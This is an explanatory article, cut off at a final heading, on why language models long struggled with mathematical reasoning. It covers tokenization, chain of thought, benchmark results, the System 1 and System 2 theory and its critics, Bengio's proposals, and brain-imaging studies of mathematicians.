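# Mathematical reasoning in large language models and the System 1 and System 2 account of what was missing

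## How a language model answers a mathematics question

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM or Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network that continues text. People use these models to translate, write computer programs, hold conversations and do mathematics. Mathematical reasoning means getting from the statement of a problem to a correct answer or proof through several steps that depend on one another. Until about 2024, models were notoriously weak at this, and those that could write a passable essay on almost anything still got school word problems wrong. A common explanation drew on psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). It held that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had produced System 1 without System 2. Whether that is a good description depends partly on the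 fairly mechanical process that takes a model from question to answer.

### Tokens, layers and passes

The network takes in text as tokens rather than letters, and a token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. Byte pair encoding, the usual way of choosing the vocabulary, starts with single characters. It finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, but numbers are split less predictably. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, point out that under GPT-3's scheme 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split a long number into groups of three digits from the left, while PaLM and Meta's Llama models use one token per digit.

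The way a number is split into tokens affects how accurately a model adds. Splitting 8302080 from the left gives 830, 208 and 0, so the groups do not correspond to millions and thousands, and they may not line up with the groups in the answer. When Singh and Strouse added commas to the numbers, which forces the split into 8, 302 and 080, GPT-3.5's accuracy at adding numbers of seven to nine digits rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators worked about as well, so familiarity with the comma format does not explain the gain. Without separators, accuracy was 8.25% when the sum had more digits than either number being added, and nearly every wrong answer had a mistake in the fourth digit, which is the first digit of the second token. Some of what looked like poor arithmetic in these models was therefore an effect of how the digits were split into tokens.

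Training consists of predicting the next token. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, give the standard objective, which for a single text x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on comes to making this sum as large as possible:

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Here p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability the network gives the actual third token, given the first two. Each term is zero if the network gave the actual token a probability of 1, and becomes more negative as that probability falls. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the sum over an enormous collection of books, web pages and code.

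Nearly all of these networks are transformers, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer is a stack of layers with the same structure. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers (512 in the original design). In every layer, an attention step mixes in information from other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. In the part that generates text, a mask prevents any position from using information from later ones. The original stack had six layers. Current models have many more, but each uses the same number for every question.

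A forward pass is one run through the whole stack. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software selects either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the longer text through the stack in the next pass. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on language models and causation, gives the example of a text that breaks off at "process of knowledge". The model took six passes to add "acquisition, justification, and understanding", one for each word and comma.

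Every token gets one pass through the same number of layers, so the word "and" in that example received as many successive stages of computation as the last digit of a long multiplication would. A person can pause over a harder question, but a plain language model can add more successive passes before its answer only by writing more tokens first.

### One problem, answered at once and in steps

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, the dataset that most of the early work on this subject used as a test. It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins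 with four, and sells the rest at the farmers' market for 2 dollars each. The task is to find how much she makes a day. She has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left to sell, so she makes 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.

Suppose the model has to answer directly, so its input ends with "The answer is" and the next token should be 18. In a single forward pass, it has to pick out the relevant numbers, treat the breakfast and the muffins as subtractions, arrive at 9 and double it. The 9 never appears in the text. If it exists at all, it is a pattern of activity in an intermediate layer, and it has to form early enough to leave some layers for the multiplication. A model with one token per digit has the same difficulty, even though it gets two passes, because the choice of "1" as the first digit already depends on the size of the product.

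When the same network writes out its steps, it first produces "16 − 3 − 4 = 9". The 9 is then part of the text that every later pass receives as input, so the pass that follows "9 × 2 =" has only one small multiplication to do. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called these intermediate steps a chain of thought. They elicited the steps by putting a few worked examples before the question, and argued that the steps allow more computation for problems that need more reasoning. They also saw the steps as a window into how the model reached its answer, but left open how fully the text accounts for the computation behind it.

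Writing the steps down did not guarantee that a model would use them. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) includes five attempts at Janet's problem by Mistral 7B, a small model of about seven billion parameters, each following the phrase "Let's think step by step". The answers were 24, 18, 12, 5 and 720 dollars. In the attempt that ended in 24, the model correctly worked out that 9 eggs remain and then wrote "12 x 2". In the attempt that ended in 720, it turned the muffins into an algebraic unknown and arrived at 360 eggs. Even the correct attempt continued past 18 into a new exercise, numbered 66, in which Janet sells 12 eggs a day, as a page of exercises might. Five random samples cannot establish an error rate, but they show that the next pass can go wrong even when a correct intermediate result is already in the text. On GSM8K as a whole, the same model got 5.9% right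 when it answered directly.

Newer small models have done better on this problem. *In Good GRACEs* (2025), a paper on how to choose the models that teach smaller ones, prints solutions from Gemma-2-9B and from Qwen-2.5-3B, which has fewer than half as many parameters as Mistral 7B. Both models reach 18 in a few orderly lines. The comparison is loose because both had additional training to follow instructions, which the base version of Mistral lacked, and because the problem had been public since 2021 and may have been in their training data.

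### Fluent prose and exact answers

The same training produces good prose and bad sums largely because prose allows more acceptable continuations than arithmetic does. "Janet takes the remaining eggs to" could be followed equally well by "the market", "her stall" or "town", but the only correct continuation of "16 − 3 − 4 =" is 9.

The training objective treats uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about numbers the same way. Suppose a network divides its probability evenly among three synonyms at one point in a text and among three candidate numbers at another. In both places the correct token has a probability of one third and contributes log(1/3), or about −1.1, to the sum of log-probabilities. Any of the synonyms would serve the reader, but a number sampled from the three candidates would be wrong two times out of three. In a worked solution of sixty tokens, perhaps three or four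 carry the arithmetic, so a network can predict solutions very well on average and still be unreliable at the tokens that determine whether they are right. *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) remarks in a footnote that the question a language model fundamentally answers is whether a sequence of characters is language-like.

An early mistake does more damage in a calculation than in an essay, because a wrong number in the second line spoils everything that depends on it. Cobbe and colleagues stressed this sensitivity and added that the models of the time had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a model will get a two-step problem right about 90% of the time and an eight-step problem right about 66% of the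 time.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that the training objective itself affects calculation. The paper tested GPT-4 on pairs of tasks that were equally difficult but not equally common on the internet. Asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6, where the correct answer is 490.2. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears all over the web, while the second has no particular use. The likelihood of the answer also mattered. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. McCoy and colleagues looked for situations in which they expected failure, so these percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. The paired comparison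 is still persuasive, because a procedure that computed the function would work equally well whether or not the formula was famous.

Training a model to predict the next token does not rule out exact calculation, because much of the training text contains correct sums and a perfect predictor of that text would have to produce them. Zelikman and colleagues similarly observe that, in principle, written reasoning gives no advantage to an ideal language model, which would already predict the text correctly without it. The stereotyped mistakes in long addition also support this view, since Singh and Strouse took them as a sign that the model was following some systematic, if flawed, procedure and was not just matching a problem to similar ones. However, exactness was only one small contributor among many to success at prediction, and the networks had a limited number of layers in which to achieve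 it.

### The scores of 2021 to 2023

Language models did poorly in the first large tests of mathematics. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with final answers in a fixed format so that a computer could mark them. The models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The largest, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2%, less than a version of its predecessor GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and extra training on mathematics. The researchers also gave 20 of the problems to a handful of university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A computer science PhD student who did not much like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. These models were less accurate when they had to write out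 a solution before the answer.

GSM8K is much easier, and scores on it were higher but still poor for grade-school material. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained a GPT-3 model with six billion parameters on the dataset's solutions and got 20.6%, or 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer. A year later, Wei and colleagues tested PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and got 17.9% with direct answers and 56.9% with a chain of thought.

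Both of the 2021 papers extrapolated their results to larger models. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K by their basic training method. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that reaching 40% on MATH would take about 10³⁵, which they called impractical, and concluded that the field would need new algorithms. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports 81.5% on GSM8K for a system built on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, several million times fewer than the forecast, after training on synthetic problems whose solutions were written as short Python programs. The computer running the program does the arithmetic, so this result is better evidence about setting up a calculation than about carrying one out. It still shows that increasing model size was not the only way to improve performance, as Hendrycks and colleagues had suspected.

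In March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his co-author could still reasonably find AI impressive for its "mastery of language, but not so much in terms of mathematical reasoning". They attributed the gap to missing System 2 abilities.

The claim no longer holds in that general form. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Progress has been uneven, however. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out, rather than to more reasoning within one forward pass. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5, a much later model than GPT-4, solved 45% of a set of fairly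 easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately. The question is now what the earlier models lacked, what has supplied it since, and how much is still missing.

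## The System 1 and System 2 account and its application to deep learning

The idea that language models had intuition but could not deliberate comes from a theory about people, which psychologists developed from the 1970s onwards to explain why intelligent adults make the same mistakes on short reasoning problems. Psychologists have argued about the theory ever since, and several of their objections apply equally to the version AI researchers adopted.

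### The theory in psychology

The theory grew partly out of Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must decide which to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, since an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 3 could. Only about 10% of people get this right, according to *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013). Most choose A alone or A and 3, the symbols that the rule mentions. In the mid-1970s, Wason and Jonathan Evans found that people who had picked the matching symbols justified their choice by the logic of the task, which suggested that one process had produced the choice and another the explanation.

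Psychologists went on to propose many similar theories. In 1996 Steven Sloman proposed that an intuitive and a deliberate process run in parallel and compete. In 1999 Keith Stanovich tabulated about a dozen such theories and used "System 1" and "System 2" as neutral labels for the two sets of properties; by 2004 his list had 23 entries. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels famous. Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich differ from Sloman in holding that System 1 supplies a default answer, which System 2 may override.

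Much of the evidence comes from arguments in which logic and belief conflict. In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. People accepted this argument 71% of the time: no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. It is invalid, because the premises only show that some cigarettes are not addictive. They accepted an argument of the same form only 10% of the time when it concluded that some millionaires are not rich people. When later experimenters hurried people or gave them something to memorise while they reasoned, logical accuracy fell and the influence of belief rose. If the time pressure and memory task had merely made reasoning harder, answers should have drifted towards random guessing, which would have reduced the influence of belief too.

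Evans and Stanovich distinguish the features that define the two kinds of thinking from those that usually accompany them. A System 1 process is autonomous. It runs whenever its stimulus appears and makes little demand on working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. System 2 requires working memory and involves what Stanovich calls decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition apart from one's beliefs. Someone who begins a proof by supposing that the square root of 2 is a fraction has to do this. Stanovich and Toplak (2012), in *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing*, also treat autonomy and decoupling as the defining features. Speed, effort, consciousness and correctness are only typical correlates.

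When an adult answers 56 to 7 × 8, the answer is correct and follows a rule, but by this definition it comes from System 1 because practice has made it automatic. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) gives 220 × 30 as a problem that requires System 2. Most people have to work out 22 × 3 = 66, keep it in mind, count the zeros and append them to get 6,600. Deliberation can also be hasty or lead to a wrong answer. Evans and Stanovich now prefer the terms "Type 1 processes" and "Type 2 processes" because "System 1" suggests a single system and the brain has many, but AI researchers have kept the older labels.

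Stanovich also distinguishes the ability to deliberate from the disposition to do so. That disposition includes a tendency to match the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence. People who feel sure of their first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

### Objections and replies

In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Keren and Schul questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Their main objection was that the features assigned to each system do not reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer calculated that six either-or features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and that a strict two-system theory would leave 62 of them empty. Evans and Stanovich replied that no theory in psychology could meet such a standard and that nobody had proposed a theory that strict.

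Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argued that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, so one kind of process is enough to explain them. Evans and Stanovich considered this irrelevant, because any process that a computer can simulate follows rules in some sense. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's paper, countered that their model closely resembles the single-process theory they reject. The dispute also applies to neural networks, where one set of parameters produces both the direct answer and the chain of thought. This shared mechanism does not by itself show that the two ways of answering are the same in every respect that matters.

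Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, went further and recommended abandoning the two types. They argued that nobody had shown consciousness, efficiency, intention and control to correlate. A forum post, *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, relays one of their examples. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind for the price of the ball is 10 cents (the correct answer is 5), and no experimental manipulation has made people think of another number first. The response is therefore uncontrollable, but it is also intentional, because it occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem.

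Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans, Stanovich and De Neys, answered that a dual-process theory needs only one defining difference and does not depend on the rest of the list. Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a defining feature that correlates with nothing yields no predictions, and quoted passages in which the same researchers still described System 1 as fast and undemanding. Their charge of inconsistency is fair, but their charge that the theory predicts nothing is weaker, because some correlates follow from the definition. If deliberation depends on a small working memory, it should usually be slow, and people should do it less well when they have to remember something else. Experiments support the second prediction, although the effect is smaller than the popular version of the theory suggests.

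De Neys disputes the assumption that intuition cannot produce certain correct answers. In one example, a small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. Many people choose the large tray, although it gives them a 9% chance of winning instead of 10%. On the traditional view, people who choose correctly must deliberate to resist the appeal of nine red marbles. But when Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) restricted deliberation across a wide range of such tasks, average accuracy fell only from 62% to 52%.

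Other experimenters have asked people to answer a problem twice, first under a deadline while memorising something, then with unlimited time. People whose final answer was correct had usually given the same answer at the start. De Neys infers that years of schooling turn deliberate responses into intuitive ones. He concedes that nobody can prove the first answer involved no deliberation, because the theory doesn't specify how many seconds pass before deliberation begins. Tighter limits, however, have generally left the results unchanged. The finding may not extend to every kind of thinking. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, point to abundant evidence that some judgements about other people's minds come from only one kind of process.

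If System 1 can produce both the tempting answer and the correct one, it can also detect that they conflict, and De Neys uses this to explain how deliberation starts. He gives each intuition a strength between 0 and 1 and defines uncertainty as

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two competing intuitions. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.3, U is 0.4. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.6, it is 0.9. If the threshold for deliberation is 0.5, the person thinks further only in the latter case, and stops once deliberation has changed the strengths enough to bring U back below 0.5. Someone with a single wrong intuition of strength 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1 and never begins. The formula is a sketch that De Neys has not fitted to data, but it gives a reason for counting a sense of uncertainty among the requirements for deliberation: a reasoner with unlimited time and a perfect method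 would still fail if nothing triggered the method.

Dual-process theory has critics, but Güss and Powell (2026) describe it as still among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. The main lesson of the dispute for AI is that a system may not have deliberated even if its fast answer is correct, and may be able to deliberate even if its fast answer is wrong.

### From psychology to deep learning

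Yoshua Bengio first set out his version of the account for neural networks in "The Consciousness Prior" (2017). A prior, or inductive bias, is a built-in preference for some hypotheses over others. Programs that recognise objects in photographs, for instance, often have a built-in assumption that a cat moved slightly to the left is still a cat. Bengio proposed a prior modelled on conscious thought, in which each thought connects only a few concepts.

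His slides for a 2022 seminar illustrate this with the sentence "if I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground". A few facts, such as where the ball is and whether a hand is holding it, are enough to predict the outcome, and the same knowledge applies to a phone. A network that stored its knowledge in such small, reusable pieces could recombine them in new situations. Anirudh Goyal and Bengio developed the idea into a list of inductive biases for reasoning in a 2022 paper.

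Bengio brought the terms System 1 and System 2 to a wide audience in December 2019 with "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning", an invited talk at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Bengio's 2022 slides, *GFlowNets and System 2 Deep Learning*, list "Current DL", meaning the deep learning of the time, under System 1, along with "intuitive" and "fast". They list "DL 2.0" under System 2.

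In these talks, Bengio was mainly concerned with systems failing under unfamiliar conditions. Researchers usually shuffle their data before splitting it into a training set and a test set, so the test contains only the kinds of cases the system was trained on. AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021) reports that Bengio wanted test sets that deliberately reproduce the changes a system will encounter in use. GPT-4's trouble with the formula that used 7/5 instead of the familiar 9/5 is an example of the kind of failure that concerned him.

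Researchers differ in how they assign the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text slowly, one token after another, and can write out their reasoning. Roitman reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision in a single pass or a few. He is considering the whole generated text, whereas Bengio's slides describe System 1 as "1-step parallel", which fits a single forward pass. A forward pass also resembles System 1 by Evans and Stanovich's definition, since it runs the same way whatever the input. The text the model has already written can serve as a rough substitute for working memory. Whether a language model has System 2 therefore depends on whether "language model" means the network in a single pass or the network together with the text it has written.

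### An essay on how to build an AI mathematician

Bengio and Whitammer applied this programme to mathematics in a March 2024 essay. They asked what a machine should aim at if it is to discover interesting theorems rather than prove theorems that people give it. The essay contains no experiments, and they offer it as a set of ideas for a student entering the field.

They describe a mathematician's intuition as suggesting paths to investigate, and deliberate thought as checking whether each idea is consistent with everything else the mathematician knows. The result of the check may also train the intuition to make better suggestions. In their view, deep learning had provided a way to generate ideas but was weaker at finding and repairing the incoherent ones. They add that language models directly output the symbols they generate, while a person can have several more thoughts before speaking.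 That contrast has since faded, because reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, now do something similar.

Bengio and Whitammer suggest that being able to hold only a handful of items in mind is useful because it forces the brain to compress what it perceives into abstractions. They see traces of this in language, where a phrase typically has one verb and a few other elements, and in scientific equations, which involve few variables each. A machine under the same constraint could combine only a very small number of earlier statements in each step of a proof. A transformer has no such limit, since its attention steps can draw on every earlier token at once. They say it would be interesting to test whether the constraint helps. Until someone does, the small capacity of human memory could just as well be a biological limitation that people have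 learned to work around.

Bengio and Whitammer also use compression to explain what makes a theorem useful. In statistical learning, if two theories explain the data equally well and one takes n fewer bits to write down, Bayesian reasoning favours the shorter by a factor of 2ⁿ. A saving of 10 bits makes the shorter theory 1,024 times more probable. Bengio and Whitammer apply this idea to provable statements instead of observations. Given a set of theorems T, a new theorem t is useful if T with t added is still short and many provable statements follow from the enlarged set within a fixed number of steps, k.

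For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A library could list a thousand such facts separately, or it could store the one-line theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n², which yields each of them in one step. Joining the thousand facts with "and" would also produce a single theorem, but it would be as long as the list.

The set of all provable statements is far too large to compute this measure. Bengio and Whitammer propose approximations, such as counting how often later proofs use a theorem. Another option is to hide part of mathlib, a large library of theorems in the proof-checking language Lean, and test how well a learner guesses whether a hidden statement is provable before trying to prove it.

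#### Surprise and the hi-lo game

Guessing provability requires the learner to know how uncertain it is, and the essay explains the value of this with the game of hi-lo. The learner has to find a threshold between 1 and N by asking whether particular numbers are above it. If N is 1,000 and the threshold is 700, a learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining range starts with 501. This is not above the threshold, so 500 candidates remain. Asking about 751 leaves 250, and 626 leaves 125. Seven more questions reduce the candidates to at most 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, so ten questions are always enough.

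A passive learner receives the answers for numbers drawn at random. After ten draws, the gap between the nearest numbers on either side of the threshold is still about 180 wide on average. The learner can be certain of the threshold only after drawing both 700 and 701. If repeats are possible, that takes 1,500 draws on average, 500 to get one of the two and another 1,000 to get the other. With N at one million, an active learner needs 20 questions, while a passive learner needs 1.5 million draws on average.

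Asking about the middle number is best because the answer is the least certain. A question with two equally likely answers provides one bit of information, and ten bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Asking first about 990 would provide less than a tenth of a bit, since the answer is almost certainly "above". This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from the learner's lack of knowledge and can be removed by further evidence.

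Bengio and Whitammer conclude that useful theorems may also be surprising. They would measure the expected surprise of a conjecture, before anyone has a proof, by the entropy of its truth value. This entropy is one bit if the learner thinks the conjecture is equally likely to be true or false, and about 0.08 bits if the learner is 99% sure.

The hi-lo analogy is imperfect because every answer in hi-lo narrows the range, while a mathematical statement can be highly uncertain and lead nowhere. Anyone who has not looked up the trillionth digit of π would put the chance that it is even at 50%, but knowing the answer would help prove almost nothing. Surprise can therefore only suggest which statements to investigate, and the compression test is needed to decide which to keep. Bengio's 2022 slides acknowledge a similar problem in experimental design, where deterministic outcomes can be hard to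 predict. The remedy there is to ask how much an outcome would reveal about the underlying model. Another difference is that every hi-lo question takes the same effort to answer, whereas a conjecture may take an afternoon or a century to settle.

#### Lemmas as intermediate goals

The essay suggests generating conjectures with GFlowNets, networks that Bengio's group trains to produce varied candidates in proportion to their merit. To find proofs, Bengio and Whitammer recommend that the machine imitate mathematicians by setting itself lemmas, smaller results on the way to the main one. This could shorten the search. If there are ten possible moves at every step, a twelve-step proof is one of 10¹² sequences. A correct lemma at the halfway point replaces this with two searches among 10⁶ sequences each, or two million in all. The saving depends on guessing the right lemma, which again requires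 intuition.

Naming a lemma or definition also shortens everything that uses it later, so searching for proofs and preferring short descriptions support each other. For the same reason, the two authors would let new proofs build only on finished theorems, not on the intermediate lines of old proofs, so there are fewer statements to consider at each step.

An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Because the hypothesis dates from 1859, the proof provides little evidence about choosing what to conjecture, which is the essay's subject.

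### Separating knowledge from inference

A year before the essay, Bengio and his doctoral student Edward Hu made a more specific proposal about what was wrong with language models. *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* divides reasoning into knowledge and inference. The world model holds the knowledge, and the inference machine finds answers that fit both the question and the world model. A language model has to do both jobs with one network, which Bengio and Hu consider its Achilles' heel.

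Bengio and Hu use the game of Go as an example. Its rules fill less than a page, but they have so many consequences that playing at champion level takes a very large network. The world model should therefore be as compact as possible, since a large network trained on limited data can overfit. The inference machine should be large, because it has to do quickly what an exhaustive search would do slowly. Bengio and Hu compare it to a scientist who practises problem-solving for two decades and gradually becomes faster at hard questions. If the two parts are separate, the world model can also be used to generate and check an unlimited number of practice questions, so the inference machine does not run out of training data.

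Mathematics suits this proposal unusually well. The axioms and rules of inference are short and exact, and a proof checker such as Lean already stores them outside any neural network. In other domains, a system would have to learn the world model from experience, and several models may fit the same evidence. Bengio and Hu warn that a system that relies on only one of them can be confidently wrong.

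They thought further scaling was unlikely to make language models reliable, and cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse. These tasks show that size alone doesn't guarantee reliability, but they are weak evidence of a permanent limit, because they were selected for failures and because performance that worsens over one range of model sizes may improve over the next.

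Bengio and Hu doubted that a separate System 2 network would be practical, though their diagnosis might suggest the need for a new kind of machine. They suggested that System 2 might merely organise the work of networks that resemble System 1. For the short term, they proposed research into giving language models an "inner voice", intermediate text that helps explain the words around it. This is close to a chain of thought that the model learns to produce for its own use.

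### Five missing abilities and two readings

Taken together, these writings attribute five deficits to the language models of the time. Each should show up in a characteristic kind of failure.

| Missing ability | Expected failure in mathematics |
|---|---|
| Serial computation | The model fails when a problem has more dependent steps than a forward pass can carry out |
| Checking of its own steps | A wrong intermediate result stays in place and spoils everything after it |
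| Search over alternatives | The model pursues its first approach to the end, even when another would work |
| Estimates of uncertainty | Wrong answers come with as much confidence as right ones |
| Compact abstractions | The model solves familiar versions of a problem but fails when the names or numbers change |

The abilities depend on one another. Searching through alternatives helps little without a way to check which one is right, and a model that cannot estimate its own uncertainty has no basis for starting a search or a check. An improvement in one ability may therefore look like an improvement in several.

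The word "missing" can also be understood in two ways. On the weak reading, the network is adequate and only needs more steps at answer time. PaLM's much higher score on GSM8K with a chain of thought, with no change to the network, gives this reading some support. On the strong reading, models need a different architecture or training objective, and extra steps will only prolong the same faulty process. Mistral's failure to use its own correct intermediate result in the duck problem is what one would expect on the strong reading. Bengio and Hu's call for a separate world model also fits the strong reading. Bengio and Whitammer draw on both readings in their essay, recommending more thoughts before answering and also looking for a new objective.

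Language models allow a cleaner test of this than people do. De Neys could not rule out that his hurried participants had deliberated a little, but an experimenter can prevent a model from writing any intermediate tokens and knows exactly how many layers it has to compute an answer. The experimenter can then give the same network the same question and allow it a hundred intermediate tokens, or ten thousand.

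Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check. This complicates the choice between the readings because it keeps the transformer architecture but replaces the objective of predicting the next token with that of producing a correct answer. If such training supplies the missing abilities, the strong reading was wrong about the architecture and at least partly right about the objective.

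## Brain scans of mathematicians and psychological tests given to models

Adults use largely separate brain regions for language and mathematics, and brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the other. This makes it less surprising that early language models wrote fluently but calculated badly, though it does not explain the particular mistakes they made. Psychologists have puzzles that reveal when people rely on intuition, and when researchers tried these on language models, some models gave the intuitive but wrong answer more often than people do.

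### Mathematics and language in the brain

Noam Chomsky has argued that mathematical ability is an offshoot of language, while Albert Einstein reported that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, tested these views by scanning 15 professional mathematicians and 15 non-mathematicians of equal academic standing. They used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In each trial, participants heard a short statement, thought about it for four seconds and classified it as true, false or meaningless. Some statements came from algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant". Others were about nature and history, such as the treatment of debtors in ancient Greece.

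When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose in parts of the parietal, temporal and frontal lobes on both sides of the brain. All four branches of mathematics activated these regions, which overlapped with those used for simple arithmetic and for recognising written numbers. The areas that process sentences responded no more to the mathematical statements than to the non-mathematical ones, and some responded less. The non-mathematicians, who scored 37% on the mathematics, where guessing would give 33%, did not show this pattern.

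Greater difficulty probably does not explain why mathematics activated extra regions. The mathematicians classified 63% of the mathematical statements correctly and 65% of the others. Even the mathematical statements they rated as easy activated these regions more than the general-knowledge statements they rated as difficult.

Facts that people learn by heart could still be an exception, because the brain might store them as words. To test this, Amalric and Dehaene (2019), in *A distinct cortical network for mathematical knowledge in the human brain*, gave 14 mathematicians simpler statements, including the identity (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. They judged such rote facts in only 0.88 seconds on average after the sentence ended, but the same mathematical regions responded. By Evans and Stanovich's definition, recognising a familiar identity this quickly is probably a System 1 process, while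 judging an unfamiliar theorem calls for System 2. Both tasks activated the same regions, so the scans distinguish mathematics from language but not deliberation from intuition.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews the wider evidence on the language network, a set of connected areas, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond to speech, writing and signing. These areas are largely inactive while people do mathematics, follow a logical argument or read computer code.

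A brain scan shows only which regions are active during a task, but the effects of brain damage can show which regions the task requires. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can still solve mathematical problems. Other people with brain damage have trouble reasoning but appear to have full command of language. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, can also have an intellectual disability while their language is close to typical. These last two groups are the closest human parallel to a language model that writes good essays but fails at arithmetic.

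Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two patients with severe aphasia from strokes or other brain injuries, who could barely understand a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". The patients saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to work out the rule, such as reversing the list. One found 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, about as many as healthy people find. Two patients is a small sample, but aphasia this severe is rare, and even one clear case counts against the claim that an adult needs intact language to reason.

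These cases leave open whether people need language to learn to reason. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, scanned children from preschool into the early school years and found that the brain's organisation for mathematics was already in place before schooling. Preschool children can already talk, however, so this is better evidence that the organisation develops without schooling than that it develops without language.

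Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults. The language network responded only weakly to finding a rule, and no more strongly to hard syllogisms than to easy ones. Finding a rule activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that respond to many kinds of difficult task. The harder syllogisms did not activate this network but relied on other regions. So even in people, System 2 does not correspond to one place in the brain.

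*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) mentions critics who think the case for separating language from thought relies too heavily on functional MRI. In *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, an imaging study of native signers, left-hemisphere language areas were more active in one condition of a reasoning task than in a fill-in exercise. This difference supports the critics only if both conditions require equal language processing. In Kean and colleagues' experiment, the language areas responded strongly to every syllogism, presumably because participants had to read them all. Only the comparison of hard syllogisms with easy ones showed that the logic itself added nothing to the response.

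These papers are also not fully independent evidence, since Evelina Fedorenko co-wrote both the review and the study of the two patients. But Amalric and Dehaene, working in France with different tasks, reached much the same conclusion about mathematics.

### Formal and functional competence

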